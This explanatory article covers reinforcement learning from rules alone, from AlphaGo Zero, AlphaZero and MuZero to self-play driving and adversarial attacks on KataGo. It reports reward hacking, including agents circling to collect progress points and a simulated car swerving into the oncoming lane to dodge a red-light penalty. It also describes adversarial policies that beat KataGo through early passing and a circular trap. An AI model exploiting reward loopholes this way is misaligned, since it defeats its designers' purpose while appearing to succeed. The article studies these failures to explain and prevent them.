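# Reinforcement learning from rules alone in games and driving: what systems discover and what they get wrong

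## What it means to learn from rules alone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program needs no expert demonstrations, but it does need a world to act in (nearly always a simulated one), a set of permitted actions, and a formula that turns events into points. The method's most famous successes were in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 after playing only against itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) later took a similar approach to training simulated cars in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a system called Gigaflow. But Go comes with a complete scoring rule and driving does not, and how much of the success in games carries over to the road depends largely on the problems this difference causes.

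### Observation, action, reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the problem as a loop between an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a number called the reward. A driving agent might observe the positions and speeds of nearby cars, brake a little, and lose a fraction of a point for the jolt. The loop typically repeats several times per simulated second.

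The policy is the function that chooses an action from what the agent observes, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The designers write the reward function, which is the formula that produces the rewards. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the reward calculation outside the agent, even when both run on the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent can change only its behaviour. Training runs the policy through many episodes (an episode is one game or one trip) and adjusts the network so that actions that led to better results than expected become more likely.

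"Better results" means a higher return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less: for every step that a reward lies in the future, it shrinks by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ. So the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Take a car that needs three steps to reach a waypoint, with a discount factor of 0.9. On the first step nothing happens and the reward is 0. On the second the car brakes too hard and loses 0.2. On the third it reaches the waypoint and gains 1. The return is

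0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.81 × 1 = −0.18 + 0.81 = 0.63.

Suppose the car could brake gently and arrive one step later. It would collect 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, so training would favour gentle driving. But if the designers cut the penalty for hard braking from 0.2 to 0.05, the hurried drive would have the higher return, at about 0.77. This small change would make rough driving the best policy, even though nobody told the car to drive that way.

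Designers also choose the discount factor, γ (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), which sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts 0.3 seconds, a ten-second wait at a red light reduces the value of rewards beyond the light to about 72 per cent, and a one-minute wait reduces it to about 13 per cent. If the wait is long enough, running the light and incurring the penalty can give the higher return. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less.

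In self-play, the other players are copies of the learning agent. This is attractive because the opponents improve along with the agent, from beginner to expert, and nobody has to script their behavior.

The main alternative is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. The policy behaves like a human at first, but it learns only from the recordings, which contain few near-crashes. Once it drifts slightly from where a human would have been, it has no example to copy, and its errors can pile up. Many driving systems mix the two approaches. *SHRED* (2026), a self-play system for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, does without human demonstrations in the strict sense: it doesn't train on recorded trajectories, use an imitation policy as an anchor, or replay logged traffic. Other self-play systems use some human data, starting their simulated scenes from recorded positions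 or pulling the policy towards a model of human driving.

### Four meanings of "rules"

"Learning from the rules alone" covers at least four conditions, because "rules" can mean how the world changes after an action, which actions are allowed, what counts as success, or the norms that players expect of each other. Who supplies these rules differs a good deal between domains.

| Sense of "rules" | Go | Racing video game | Road driving in simulation |
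|---|---|---|---|
| How the world changes | The game | The game's physics engine | The designers, who build or choose a simulator |
| Which actions are allowed | The game | The game's controls | The designers, within what a car can do |
| What counts as success | The game | The game, for lap times and finishing order | The designers |
| Norms of conduct | The game: any legal move is fair | Partly the game's penalties, partly human judgement | Law and custom exist, but the designers decide whether to write them into the reward |

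In board games, the rules supply the first three together. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave their program AlphaZero "perfect knowledge of the game rules". From these it could compute the position after any sequence of moves, rule out illegal moves, recognise the end of the game and score it as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The team added very little to the rules; one addition was to declare a draw when a chess game ran past a maximum length. A Go player may find a move ugly or greedy, but such norms give no grounds for objecting to a legal move that wins.

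A racing game is somewhere in between. The software determines who crossed the line first, but whether the winner raced fairly is partly a matter of other drivers' judgment, for example when a driver gains a place by shoving a rival off the track.

In driving, the designers have to supply nearly everything. For Gigaflow they wrote a simplified model of a car, a set of twelve actions and a reward with nine terms for things such as reaching goals, collisions and comfort. They can check the physics against real cars, but the measure of success is harder to check. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a full measure would have to weigh: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh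 these differently, and the team found no research on how to measure whether one weighting serves them better than another.

A reward formula is easy to get badly wrong. In a simple example without discounting, a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 10 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip scores 50 − 10 = 40, while a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0, so a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. Even a penalty of 150 may be too small. The same crash then scores −100, but a completed trip still scores +100, so a policy that crashes halfway through every second trip averages 0, the same as staying parked, with one crash every 15 kilometres.

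Knox and colleagues ran this check on nine published reward functions for reinforcement learning in driving. Seven scored the half-finished trip with a crash above the parked car. None of the nine required safer driving than the team's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one came from a racing game, where this is more forgivable. Leniency has a practical excuse, since a beginner that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. These are older systems, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they do show that competent researchers can write a plausible formula without noticing which outcomes it ranks above others.

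Designers must also choose whether to put a traffic law into the reward or leave it out and see whether it emerges from the need to avoid crashes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. They penalised crossing a red light but included nothing about yielding at stop lines or crosswalks. Designers cannot always put every law into the reward. The team, for example, had yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car had yielded at a stop line. A collision penalty gives two drivers at a junction a reason to make sure one of them waits, but no reason to follow the highway code on which one it should be.

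### Opponents and fellow drivers

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they differ. The two scores add up to zero in all four outcomes, as they do in Go.

Driving is a general-sum game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose two cars, A and B, meet at a bridge with room for only one car. Each cell lists A's points first, then B's.

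| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would like to go first. But both lose from a crash, and neither gains anything if they sit there being polite.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, two drivers approaching each other on an ordinary road can each keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, they get 1 point each. Otherwise they crash and lose 10 each. "Both left" is an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone crashes, and "both right" is one for the same reason. Each is a convention, meaning one of several ways to coordinate that works only if everyone uses it. The bridge also has two such equilibria, one in which A goes first and one in which B does. In matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices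 is stable, and the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with even odds.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a certain average result against any opponent. A Go program that had learned one through self-play would keep that guarantee against unfamiliar opponents, though training may not get that close to equilibrium. Driving offers no such guarantee. A policy trained only among copies of itself that keep left may drive flawlessly with them but cause fatal crashes in a country that keeps right. Subtler habits, such as who gives way in a narrow street, can cause the same problem. *SPACeR* (2025), which proposes tying self-play to a model of human driving, treats this as one of the main obstacles to real-world use, because policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

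### Three kinds of surprise

Reward hacking means scoring well under the reward as written while defeating the designers' purpose. In a common form, an agent that earns points for progress drives in circles collecting them and never reaches the goal. Knox and colleagues prefer the word "loophole" because "hacking" blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. Their objection is reasonable, since the agent has access only to the reward values and not to the purpose behind them.

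Loopholes often come from reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a goal that the agent would rarely reach by chance. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Designers of driving systems have a strong temptation to use shaping because so much of a trip's value arrives at the end. Knox and colleagues found clear shaping in 13 of 19 publications. Rewards for staying near the centre of the lane help a car learn quickly to keep to the road, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how such rewards, combined with safety penalties, can leave a car trailing slow traffic indefinitely. Murphy explains a safe form of shaping, in which designers assign every state a potential, a number for how promising it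 is, and reward only the change in that number (with the new value discounted). The agent loses by moving away what it gained by moving closer, so it gains nothing by circling and the best policy stays the same.

Not every unexpected behaviour is a hack, however. A trained policy can surprise its designers in three ways, and they call for different responses.

A system that learns from rules alone may find a better solution than its designers knew. It scores high and does what the designers wanted, as when a Go program wins with moves that no expert taught it. The sensible response is to study the solution.

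The system may have exploited a flaw in the reward or the simulator, in which case it again scores high but defeats the purpose. When Sisask and colleagues tested their Tartu-trained policy in CARLA, a separate driving simulator, it sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. In the training simulator, the line that triggered the penalty crossed only the car's own lane, so the car could avoid the penalty by driving round the line. More training will not fix this, and may well make the system better at exploiting the flaw. The designers have to repair the reward or the simulator.

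Alternatively, the policy may do badly even by its own reward function in situations that rarely or never came up in training. In CARLA, the Tartu policy also sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns despite having room to finish them, probably because its training map had no turns like these. The reward function may be sound in such cases, but the policy lacks experience, and it is hard to know which situations to add to training before something goes wrong.

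In Go, a better solution is easy to tell from an exploited flaw, because the only goal is a legal win. In driving, people can sometimes reasonably disagree about which is which. A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction saves its passenger time and endangers nobody, but it breaks the law. Whether that is a clever solution or a loophole depends on what the designers meant to reward, and they may not have decided.

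## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: strategy from win and loss

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo did not learn from the rules alone. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page says the team first showed it thousands of expert games and then had it play against itself. Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* puts the number of expert moves at 30 million. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and people still cite it as proof that a machine can work out for itself what centuries of human play had missed, although the program that played it had also learned from human games.

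*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This estimate, the most quoted fact about the move, came from a network trained to predict human moves. AlphaGo's search and a second network, trained on the results of self-play, favoured the move anyway. Self-play therefore deserves some of the credit, but the match isn't enough to tell how much. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months earlier, called its decisions "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play" in a text published by the Barbican Centre, though this describes the next program better.

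Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) presented the next program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games and began by playing at random. Its only reward was the result of each finished game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It got no points for capturing stones or surrounding territory, so it had no shaping rewards to exploit.

### One network and one search

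AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It outputs a probability p for each of the 362 options (361 points on the board, plus passing) and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player to move.

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used for about a decade. It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Each trip from the root to a new position is called a simulation. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

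For each move a in each position s of the tree, the program stores three numbers: P, the network's probability for the move; N, how many simulations have gone through it; and Q, the average value of the positions that those simulations reached. At every step down the tree, it takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to the moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the resulting v to update N and Q for every move along the path. The sign of v flips at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.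 AlphaGo Zero relies on the network alone to estimate values, whereas earlier programs, including AlphaGo, also played games out to the end with fast, crude moves.

After the simulations, the program chose its move from the visit counts. In training games, it picked each of the first 30 moves at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visit count, so that the games would vary. After that, it played the most visited move.

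### One position, from search to update

Suppose a position offers three moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All the numbers in this example are invented, and c is 1. The early simulations through A return values averaging 0.1, while those through B average 0.4. After nine simulations the search looks like this:

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Q + bonus |
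|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 3 / 4 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.3 × 3 / 7 = 0.13 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The tenth simulation goes through A, even though B has the better average, because the network rates A highly and the search has tried it only three times. If the new position is slightly bad, with a value of −0.1, A's average drops to (3 × 0.1 − 0.1) / 4 = 0.05. If later simulations keep returning about 0.05 for A and 0.4 for B, then after twenty simulations A has 5 visits, B has 15 and C has none. Dividing these counts by twenty gives the search probabilities π, which are 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C. The network alone would have played A, but the search gives B the highest probability.

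The program stores the position together with π and waits for the game to end. Suppose the player to move goes on to win, so the result z is +1, and the network's estimate had been v = 0.2. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The middle term, summed over the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term keeps the parameters small, which helps prevent the network from memorising particular games. The example omits this last term. Before the update, the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 for the forecast plus 1.03 for the moves, or 1.67. If the update shifts the probabilities to 0.5, 0.42 and 0.08 and the forecast to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.49 + 0.82 = 1.31. Real updates are much smaller, and each averages over 2,048 positions.

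This works because the search usually plays better than the network that guides it. The network evaluates a position without looking ahead, while the search checks that evaluation against what happens several moves later. Training the network to copy the search therefore makes the network stronger. The stronger network then guides the next search, which uses fewer simulations on bad moves and finds even better ones. Training also uses the result of the game, because otherwise the network and the search could agree more and more while both being wrong about who was winning.

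Looking ahead still helps AlphaGo Zero a great deal after training. Go programs, like chess players, have Elo ratings, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of the time. The finished AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, but its network alone, playing the most probable move without search, was rated 3,055.

Training isn't guaranteed to improve the network in every round, so after every 1,000 training steps, Silver and colleagues had the new network play 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced the best one only if it won more than 55 per cent. They also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search, so that the search would occasionally try moves with low probabilities. Move C in the example had a low probability and got no visits, so without noise the program might never find it, even if it were a brilliant move. But the noise can't cover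 every kind of position, and KataGo, a later program of the same type, turned out to have gaps that weak players could exploit.

### Three days and forty days

The team trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random play each time. The shorter run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, although it ran on 4 specialised chips and its opponent ran on 48. The longer run used a network twice as deep, took about 40 days and produced 29 million games.

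| Program | Human games in training | Result | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero had a better network than the older AlphaGo, so its 100–0 win doesn't isolate the effect of learning without human games. When the team trained different network designs on the same set of games, a more modern architecture added over 600 Elo points, and merging the older AlphaGo's two separate networks into one added around another 600. The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer test of learning from humans, because Master used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some hand-written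 features. Master lost clearly, though not 100–0.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the human data. The team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It matched professionals' moves about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. A Go program can therefore play well without playing like a professional. A driving program can't ignore how people drive so easily, because it shares the road with people who expect it to drive like them.

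### What it found in Go, and in what order

AlphaGo Zero's play improved quickly over the three-day run. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture), influence and territory. At 70 hours, it played balanced games with several fights at once.

It also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have refined over generations. It later dropped some of these. After ten hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was weak. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. The variation it used is also common among professionals, but it later switched to a new one. By the end of training it preferred several corner sequences that had been unknown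 to human players.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends to escape, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board until the escaping stones hit the edge or reach a friendly stone. Human beginners learn this in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues report the delay without explaining it. One plausible reason is that people learn the ladder as a rule ("keep going in the same direction and see what is at the other end"), while the program had to learn from wins and losses that a stone on the far side of the board can decide a fight on this side. Self-play does not always learn early what people find easy, and this matters more in a car, where people might assume that a skilled system has learned the simple things.

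### Chess and shogi

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, applied nearly the same method to three games under the name AlphaZero. The value output now estimated the expected result, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) allow draws. The program now kept updating a single network instead of testing each new one against the best so far. It also no longer used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, since this isn't true of chess, where pawns only move forward.

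Training took 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. These times sound short, but the team used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games. AlphaZero then faced the strongest available program in each game:

- In chess it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.
- In shogi it won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.
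- In Go it won 61 per cent of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero also beat both a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of prepared openings by a large margin. The hardware was hard to compare, since Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and AlphaZero on chips built for neural networks. But AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth as much time as Stockfish to choose its moves.

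Earlier chess engines relied on handwritten evaluation formulas. Strong players and programmers wrote Stockfish's, with points for material, king safety and so on, and the engine applied it to about 60 million positions per second. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second and used its network to focus on the few lines that looked promising. In several games it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage that helped it only many moves later, which is difficult to justify with a formula that counts pieces. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) mention in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that human analysts also noticed it tended to advance the pawns near the edges of the board.

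McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined the network at many points during training. They tested how well concepts from Stockfish's formula could account for AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning. Material came first, and the values the network implicitly gave the pieces settled near those in chess textbooks. Mobility and king safety followed. Knowledge of openings then developed quickly, between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps of a million-step run. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, judged games between versions from different stages before seeing these results and described much the same order.

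The order resembles how a person learns chess, but the openings developed differently. Nearly all early recorded human games begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players added alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero began with every first move about equally likely and narrowed them down. It took up some human openings and discarded others. For example, after both sides advanced the king's pawn, it briefly favoured advancing the queen's pawn as well, then switched to developing a knight. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but almost never the other.

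Separate training runs also produced different play. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Of four runs, two gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as high a probability. This difference is harmless in chess, because either reply works whatever the opponent has learned, but cars from different runs could endanger each other if they learned different traffic conventions.

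### MuZero: learning what moves do

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to work out which position each move leads to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces this knowledge with a learned model. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part takes this list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third uses the list to predict the move probabilities and the value. Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next five steps of real play, so the numbers need not describe the board in a way a person would recognise, as long as they help with planning. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set new records for average and median score across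 57 Atari video games. But the game still supplied the legal moves in the current position, enforced the rules and reported the score. MuZero learned what its actions do, but it still depended on the game to define success, which is the harder problem in driving.

### How much was built in?

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the slate was far from blank. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search into the system rather than leaving the program to learn it, and they supplied the rules and the layout of the board. They chose a convolutional network, which recognises the same local pattern wherever it appears and so suits Go very well, and used the board's symmetries to multiply the training data. Several of the team were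 experienced builders of Go programs, and one was Fan Hui. Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's earlier Atari system had much less built in, and guessed that it would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero is evidence that building in the right structure helps.

Silver and colleagues openly list the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, the grid and the symmetries. They used "without human knowledge" to mean without human knowledge of how to play well, all of which the program had to find for itself. Later systems showed that some of the built-in knowledge was unnecessary. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It also used the same kind of network for chess, although it suits chess less well because a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Marcus had objected that DeepMind had not reported testing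 the approach outside board games, and he expected that handling both board games and Atari would require a broader set of built-in machinery. MuZero handled both with one algorithm and fewer built-in rules, which answers his objection well.

However, the tree search and the convolutional network remained through all of these steps. Marcus was right about this, and none of these systems gives much support to the claim that a general learner needs only experience. His point about scope is more useful for driving. He wrote that AlphaZero's success suggests its methods may suffice for "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games", and perhaps not beyond them. City driving has none of these properties. Drivers can't see around corners or know each other's plans, there are many of them, their interests partly agree, the same action can have different results, and steering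 is continuous. MuZero's Atari results go slightly beyond that list, but a single-player video game with a score on the screen is still very different from a junction.

### What people learned from the programs

After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. Free programs built on the same ideas appeared that year, so players could soon learn from them.

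Researchers can measure how human play changed afterwards by having a program grade players' moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) did this for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, summarises several related studies. In one, the quality of players' moves stayed roughly flat until a free program came out in early 2017, rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at two points within two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

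Professionals might have been improving for other reasons, so timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. The best evidence that they did comes from a natural experiment in the same review. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did.

Players' moves came to resemble those of the programs, and the agreement rose steeply from 2017. Players might have memorised the programs' openings, but that would not explain a lasting change in the middle of the game. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that by move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so from there on players have to think for themselves.

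Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for such a change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured strategic tension, their term for how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. To do this, they placed an extra stone at random and had KataGo predict how the ownership of each group and each disputed area would change. They linked those that changed together, more strongly if they were close, and used the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix as the position's tension. As tension rises, a player is less able to treat each fight separately, because a single move may affect several at once.

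Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019. It then stayed above its old level but slightly below that of a strong AI program. Better play alone doesn't explain the rise, because tension is lower among higher-ranked players. Beginners create a lot of it by starting messy fights they can't finish. Measured by the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, modern professionals' games are close to those of strong programs and far from those of beginners. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled.

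The conclusion is plausible for the years after 2016 but weaker for the earlier part of the rise, which began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Go programs of that period played at the level of strong amateurs, so professionals probably had little reason to imitate them. The study also compares periods of about 150 games each and has no group of players without access to AI, so it can't separate AI's influence from other changes in professional Go as well as the army study can.

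Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to people directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched the network's internal activity for directions that separated the lines AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and treated each direction as a possible concept. To check that a concept was useful, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version improved on new examples. They also discarded any concept they could explain as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

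Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and solved new puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would immediately develop a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to move a pawn, and then retreats it to the natural square. The extra bishop move helps because Black's pawn move weakens the cover around the king just enough that White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead.

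Before the lesson, the four grandmasters together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles, and afterwards in 24 of 51. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study was small and had no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero. However, the scores may understate what the players learned. The earlier version of the paper reports that, after the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

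## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

KataGo is a free Go program that the programmer David Wu published in 2019. It learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says DeepMind kept AlphaZero simple on purpose, which left many easy improvements for others to make. For example, each layer of AlphaZero's network passed information only between nearby points, so a fight in one corner affected the network's evaluation of the opposite corner only after many layers. Wu added a step that combines information from the whole board within a single layer, and the network became much stronger.

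Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo as a target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and in Go each side already tries to exploit the other's mistakes. KataGo also searches ahead, so it can correct its network's first choice of move. In a sample of middle-game positions in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), the move KataGo picked after searching matched the network's first choice 74 per cent of the time.

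People can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he had five hours for his moves in the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They called this method "victim-play". In self-play, both sides keep learning, so a trick that works at first may later stop working. Here KataGo's network never changed, so the adversary could keep using any weakness it found.

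The adversary used KataGo's own training method with a few changes. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. An ordinary search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves instead. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can do this, and the adversary had no other privileges. It couldn't read or alter the network's weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass.

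The adversary started by playing at random, so it would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. The team therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more.

Training an adversary to beat KataGo could have simply produced a better Go player. The team wanted to find a specific weakness, so they also tested the adversary against amateurs. It lost to players whom KataGo would have beaten easily.

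### Passing too early

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The opponent won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. Neither player scores for an empty region that touches both colours.

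Suppose the adversary plays Black. It has sealed off a corner with 20 empty points inside, and has 40 stones on the board, ten of them scattered around White's side. KataGo, as White, has 40 stones and controls the other 261 points, but this open space touches the scattered stones. Two human players would agree that the ten stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would win by 311 to 50. But if KataGo passes now, the adversary passes too, and the literal count is 60 to 40 for the adversary. White's usual bonus of 6.5 points for moving second doesn't change the result. (The numbers are invented, but the adversary won in this way.)

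Some Go players objected that this was a technicality, since KataGo had won the game by any human standard and had passed as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on. The rules varied during training, with the network given the ones that applied, and the version used in the test was at least as common as any other. KataGo has optional features that make it pass like a human, but the team had switched them off.

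The reply is right that KataGo made a mistake under its own scoring rule, but the mistake matters little in practice because even a small amount of search mostly prevents it. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent, although a version of the adversary's search that used more computation brought it back up to 88 per cent.

The team fixed the weakness by hand, forbidding KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. But the fix created a new weakness. In a standoff between two groups called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move can be to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the repaired version had to play on and lost by 25.5.

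### The circular trap

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo. It won by capturing stones, so the result didn't depend on the scoring rules.

The trap relies on Go's capture rule. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. The adversary can then capture the whole ring by filling the last empty points next to it.

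At this stage the two sides are often in a race to capture each other. Suppose the ring has six empty points left next to it and the small group inside has five, none of them shared. If KataGo starts filling the inner group's points now, it captures the group on its fifth move, before the adversary can fill the ring's sixth point. KataGo still wins if it plays elsewhere once first. But if it plays elsewhere twice, the adversary can fill two of the ring's points, leaving the ring with four while the inner group still has five. The adversary then wins the race even if KataGo moves next.

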